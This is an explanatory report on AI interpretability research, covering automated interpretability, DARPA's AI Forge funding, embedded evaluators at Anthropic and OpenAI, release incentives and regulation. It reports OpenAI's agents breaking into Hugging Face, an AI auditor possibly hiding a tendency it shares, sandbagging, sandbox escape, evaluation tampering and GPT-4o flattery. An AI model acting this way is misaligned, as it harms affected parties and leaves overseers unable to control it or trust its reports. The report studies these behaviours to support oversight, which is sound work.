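Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. If current approaches to explanation fail, he thinks researchers should look for better ones.

He is right about the experimental advantages. A researcher can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and delete any part without harming the original. But people designed the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produced, and even a deterministic system may have no short description. His reply is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that an explanation of a frontier model would be short enough to use.

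Potts also rejects the claim that engineering can do without theory, arguing that studying how networks behave has led to better designs. He says research on the circuit that completes repeated phrases improved a family of alternatives to the transformer, and analysis of how models represent word order helped make very long prompts possible. On this view, understanding also grows with scale because developers need it to scale further. But improving a design requires knowing much less than everything the trained model might do.

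Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still lacked a success story for interpretability in safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering that year, people noticed it from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. The probes in Gemini and the steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since provided partial successes. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

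### AI systems as interpreters

If explanations are too long for people to produce, AI systems might produce them. Language models already do much of the routine work, such as labeling dictionary features, sorting the nodes of attribution graphs and investigating models with planted flaws. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six main directions for the field, and propose guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

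Labelling features is cheap. In the procedure that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 115 passages per feature. At 100 tokens per passage, labelling 30 million features, the size of the largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would take about 345 billion tokens. This would cost roughly $52,000 at GPT-4o-mini's launch price of 15 cents per million input tokens.

Explaining how features work together would cost far more. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. At the same price per token, testing every pair would cost about $67 billion, even if each test took only 1,000 tokens, and that excludes groups of three. Most pairs are never active together, and a good investigator would test only the promising ones. That makes the search affordable, but the researchers then have to trust the investigator's choice of what to skip.

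The explanations also need checking. The second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which tests each label, is likely to share some of the first copy's mistakes. People can check a random sample, but even if they find no errors in 300 labels, up to about 1% of all labels could still be wrong. For 30 million features, that would be up to 300,000 unidentified wrong labels. Causal tests are more demanding, and Claude Opus 4.7 did little better than chance on one such test when it saw only example passages.

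Researchers who plant flaws in a model know what an investigator should find, but the AI investigator in AuditBench often missed the planted flaws, even with the best tool. A more capable investigator would probably do better, but developers would need a reason to trust it. If it has the same hidden tendency as the model under study, it might leave that tendency out of its report. A weaker model may be easier to trust but is more likely to miss something.

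Kaplan is more optimistic about monitoring than about full explanation. According to IT之家, he thinks monitoring models can help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if developers improve them in proportion to the models they monitor. This is easier than full explanation because an escape leaves traces that someone can confirm.

AI has advanced mathematics quickly, but mathematics has proof checkers that can reject any faulty step. Interpretability has no comparable checker outside the narrow properties that verifiers handle. Pretraining researchers, however, can quickly test whether a new method lowers the loss. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than it speeds up explanation. OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. It also expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment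 and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the full acceleration possible in pretraining.

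## Money, access and incentives

A solvable problem can stay unsolved if nobody funds the work, or if the people who want to do it cannot get access to the models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, made a version of this argument in June 2026 in *AI Forge*, a research guide for universities. It produced the guide with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guide describes problems in interpretability and security that "lack immediate commercial payoff". DARPA argues that private industry therefore concentrates on other things, which leaves these problems underfunded.

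DARPA's claim is about what military and intelligence agencies need, such as systems that meet strict certification standards, not about interpretability as a whole. DARPA gives no spending figures to support it.

### What AI Forge pays for

The guide sets fifteen challenges, five each in interpretability, control (keeping a system within its operators' intent) and robustness against attack. In interpretability, DARPA wants causal experiments that predict how a model will behave under stress, and automated methods that do not produce fluent but false explanations. It also wants ways to trace an agent's sequence of actions and to evaluate scientific results that exceed human expertise. Another challenge is to find the causes of failures that appear only after a long series of interactions. Researchers must do this without seeing inside the model, a limit many users of AI would also face.

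On robustness, DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee clean data for a model trained on the internet, so it asks for ways to limit the damage from a few poisoned files. It also wants defences against AI attackers that make thousands of attempts a second, and against adversaries who control some of the agents in a team. The other two challenges are protecting models that keep learning after release and agreeing on benchmarks.

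AI Forge projects are small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request for information from universities, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year's work. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million, excluding computing. A press release from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives $40 million for AI Forge. If all of that went to projects at the first-round cap, it would pay for about 26, or roughly nine in each area.

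According to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page, nearly 130 universities responded to the request. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, and project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. In August 2026 the programme's site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

DARPA also promises universities access to frontier-scale computing and models. In the first round, this access comes through the cloud, and applicants estimate how many model credits they need. Credits for prompting a closed model are enough to study its failures from outside. Finding which internal mechanism caused a decision also requires the model's activations, so a team would have to use an open-weight model or get extra access from a company.

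### Comparing budgets

AI Forge's $40 million is less than 1% of the $5 billion-plus announced for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Department of War alone expects to contribute more than $1.5 billion over fiscal years 2026 and 2027 (MyChesCo, *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*).

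This comparison is only a rough guide to priorities. Genesis pays for scientific data, computing and instruments, all of which cost more than a university team's salaries. Other budgets also pay for related research under different names. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a defence grant of $7.5 million over five years for combining machine learning with logical reasoning, partly to make AI more transparent. Five universities share the grant, an average of $300,000 a year each. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes DARPA's CLARA programme, which also combines the two so that proofs can cover the result. Neither project aims to explain an existing frontier model, so the total for interpretability depends heavily on whether one includes such work.

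Papers are also hard to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. That category covers more than interpretability but only part of security research. The estimate also predates most work on today's language models and leaves out research that companies do not publish.

Private money complicates DARPA's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. That is over 125 times the AI Forge budget, although the price of a company is not directly comparable to a research budget. If the report is right, at least one developer saw a large commercial payoff in interpretability.

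DARPA could still be right about some kinds of research. A developer has good reason to pay for tools that help it debug its own models, but less reason to pay for evidence that lets outsiders judge those models or for basic theory that its competitors could also use.

### What outsiders can reach

Most of the studies of production models in earlier sections came from the models' owners. Anthropic studied Claude, OpenAI studied GPT-4 and Google DeepMind studied Gemini. Most other researchers have used open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They can record every activation in these models, change any weight and publish results that others can repeat. But a mechanism in a model with 8 billion weights may not exist in a frontier model, or may work differently there.

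Companies have sound reasons to keep their weights private, since a thief could strip out the safeguards and wider access means more insiders who could leak something. For years the usual compromise was to let a few outside testers send prompts. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

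Such access works well for measuring what a model can do, but investigating what went wrong requires more. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

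### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

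Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can object to redactions in public without revealing the removed text. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

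METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval if the stakes justify it. Evaluators can run most behavioural tests without knowing the architecture, but its absence greatly hinders research into how a model works. To build a replacement model, for instance, a researcher must know how the layers of the original fit together.

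OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Their work and its limits differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; narrow redactions but no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Less scope than METR had proposed |
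| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; pre-approved employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

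ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints. But much of what an employee learns comes from colleagues. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo's staff may publish something they learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

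Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not meet the original pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, is harsher, though OpenAI itself wrote the footnote it cites on METR's reduced scope.

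Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its embedded staff. Readers who know these conditions can discount a conclusion if the evaluators lacked the access to support it.

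The teams are also small for the task. Six people working full time for four months have about 4,000 hours. The UK institute's investigators had 240 hours to find sandbagging in just five models, and misjudged three of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff.

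The agreements do less for interpretability than for risk assessment. Goodfire is the only one of the four at OpenAI whose main task is to study model internals, and it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The agreements give university researchers no access. The companies still choose their evaluators, so critics whose findings might be unwelcome have no right to examine the models.

### Reasons to release early

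A developer pays the full cost of delaying a model but bears only part of the harm if the model fails. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $100 million in sales and prevent an expected $300 million of harm. If the company would bear a quarter of that harm, testing would save it only $75 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the extra month, even though testing would leave society $200 million better off. Testing would be worthwhile for the company if courts made it pay for more than a third of the harm. Lawsuits could increase the share that developers pay. According to ITPro, California, in its case against OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

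Competition gives companies a reason not to delay releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous abilities. But TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that OpenAI did not rule out releasing a model it rates as a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

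Companies can also revise their own rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 policy with one that did set capability thresholds for level four. The new policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. Pressure to release may not have caused the change, but the original promise did not bind the company when it released the model.

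Some incentives favour security. A developer can lose customers if its model is stolen or its agent goes rogue, and a cheap probe that blocks harmful requests protects a product immediately. A complete explanation of the model might take years and bring in no extra revenue.

### What laws require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. A developer may go without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

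California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

These laws require evidence of testing and protection, but not an explanation of how a model computes its answers. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but the explanation only has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. A bank could explain that an applicant's debts led to a refusal without knowing which features inside the model were active.

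Legislators could require companies to disclose which interpretability methods they used before releasing a model and what they found, as Amodei proposed in 2025. A company that used none would have to say so. Legislators could hardly demand more at present, because no developer can fully explain a frontier model.

In the United States, companies have also made voluntary pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Their first agreements differ, which suggests that the promise leaves companies a lot of discretion in how they carry it out.

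### Benchmarks and repeated experiments

Common standards would cost far less than training a frontier model, but researchers have agreed on few. DARPA wants a common framework for testing robustness to replace what it calls ad-hoc evaluations. Interpretability researchers disagree even on what a high score should mean.

Limited access also makes results harder to repeat. Arora and colleagues found a circuit in Llama much like the Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using neurons instead of transcoders. This supports the original finding but does not repeat the experiment. If they had found nothing similar, the original finding could still have been correct, because the two models might work differently. Only Anthropic, or someone with its permission, can rerun the test on the original weights.

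Replication has been valuable where the models are public. Several groups tested dictionary features against simple probes, and their similar results helped persuade Google DeepMind to change its priorities. AI Forge encourages such work by asking projects to share their results under permissive open-source licences.

### Paying for interpretability and buying it

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes three proposals to US policymakers. The federal government should treat interpretability as a strategic priority and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy successful tools. It should sign research agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups attack AI systems together and try to fix the weaknesses they find. Agencies should also prefer interpretable systems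 when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. The memo's acknowledgements include Lee Sharkey, lead author of the survey of open problems in the field, so its case for funding partly reflects the views of people who might receive the money.

AI Forge partly carries out the first two proposals by funding interpretability and bringing agencies, companies and universities together. The proposed preference for buying interpretable systems would be harder to put into practice. The memo suggests counting the lack of understanding of a system as a cost. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one $11 million, adding $2 million to the opaque bid for the risk would make the interpretable system win. But the agency has no accepted measure for deciding whether to add $2 million or $200,000, or which system is easier to interpret. A seller might then profit from explanations that sound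 convincing, whether or not they are accurate.

The federation's memo acknowledges this difficulty, saying that standard metrics may be premature but that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could begin to develop them. Starting with metrics makes sense because the money for buying interpretable systems would otherwise go to whichever systems score best on the first crude measure.

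### Have the returns been too low?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a large model can be explained briefly, and they argue that years of effort and investment in mechanistic interpretability have produced few practical results. If they are right, a larger budget would mostly pay for more work with similarly few results. Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders supports their argument, because its team had full access to the company's own models and stopped for scientific reasons.

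One reply is that a single disappointing method does not discredit the field. The same research groups have produced probes that now protect Gemini and Claude, and the money that went into dictionaries can fund other work. The federation argues that understanding future systems would be valuable enough to justify the investment even though success is uncertain. That is a reason to fund research, but it does not show that a lack of funding has held it back.

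In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had the weights, the computing power, one of the strongest teams in the field and a chief executive who wanted the project to succeed, so the target offers a rough test of what money, access and incentives can achieve. The federation also cites his estimate of 5 to 10 years for the harder goal of reliably understanding a model's internals.

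With 2027 weeks away, the published evidence falls well short of the target. Internal methods have had some successes, but an auditor with natural language autoencoders still missed a planted motivation in at least 85% of attempts. Anthropic may have better methods that it has not published. But nobody knows how many problems there are in total, so even Anthropic could not easily establish that it had met a target of "most problems".

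The gap persists even where researchers have both money and access, so scarce money and closed models cannot fully explain it. More money would still help, for example by paying for larger dictionaries that cover rarer concepts, but spending it on better tests of explanations might achieve more.

Security responds more directly to effort. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the differences in robustness between models to differences in effort. Testers can also find many weaknesses by sending prompts, without access to the weights. Weak incentives therefore better explain why a model falls to a known jailbreak in ten minutes than why a developer cannot describe its own model's mechanisms.
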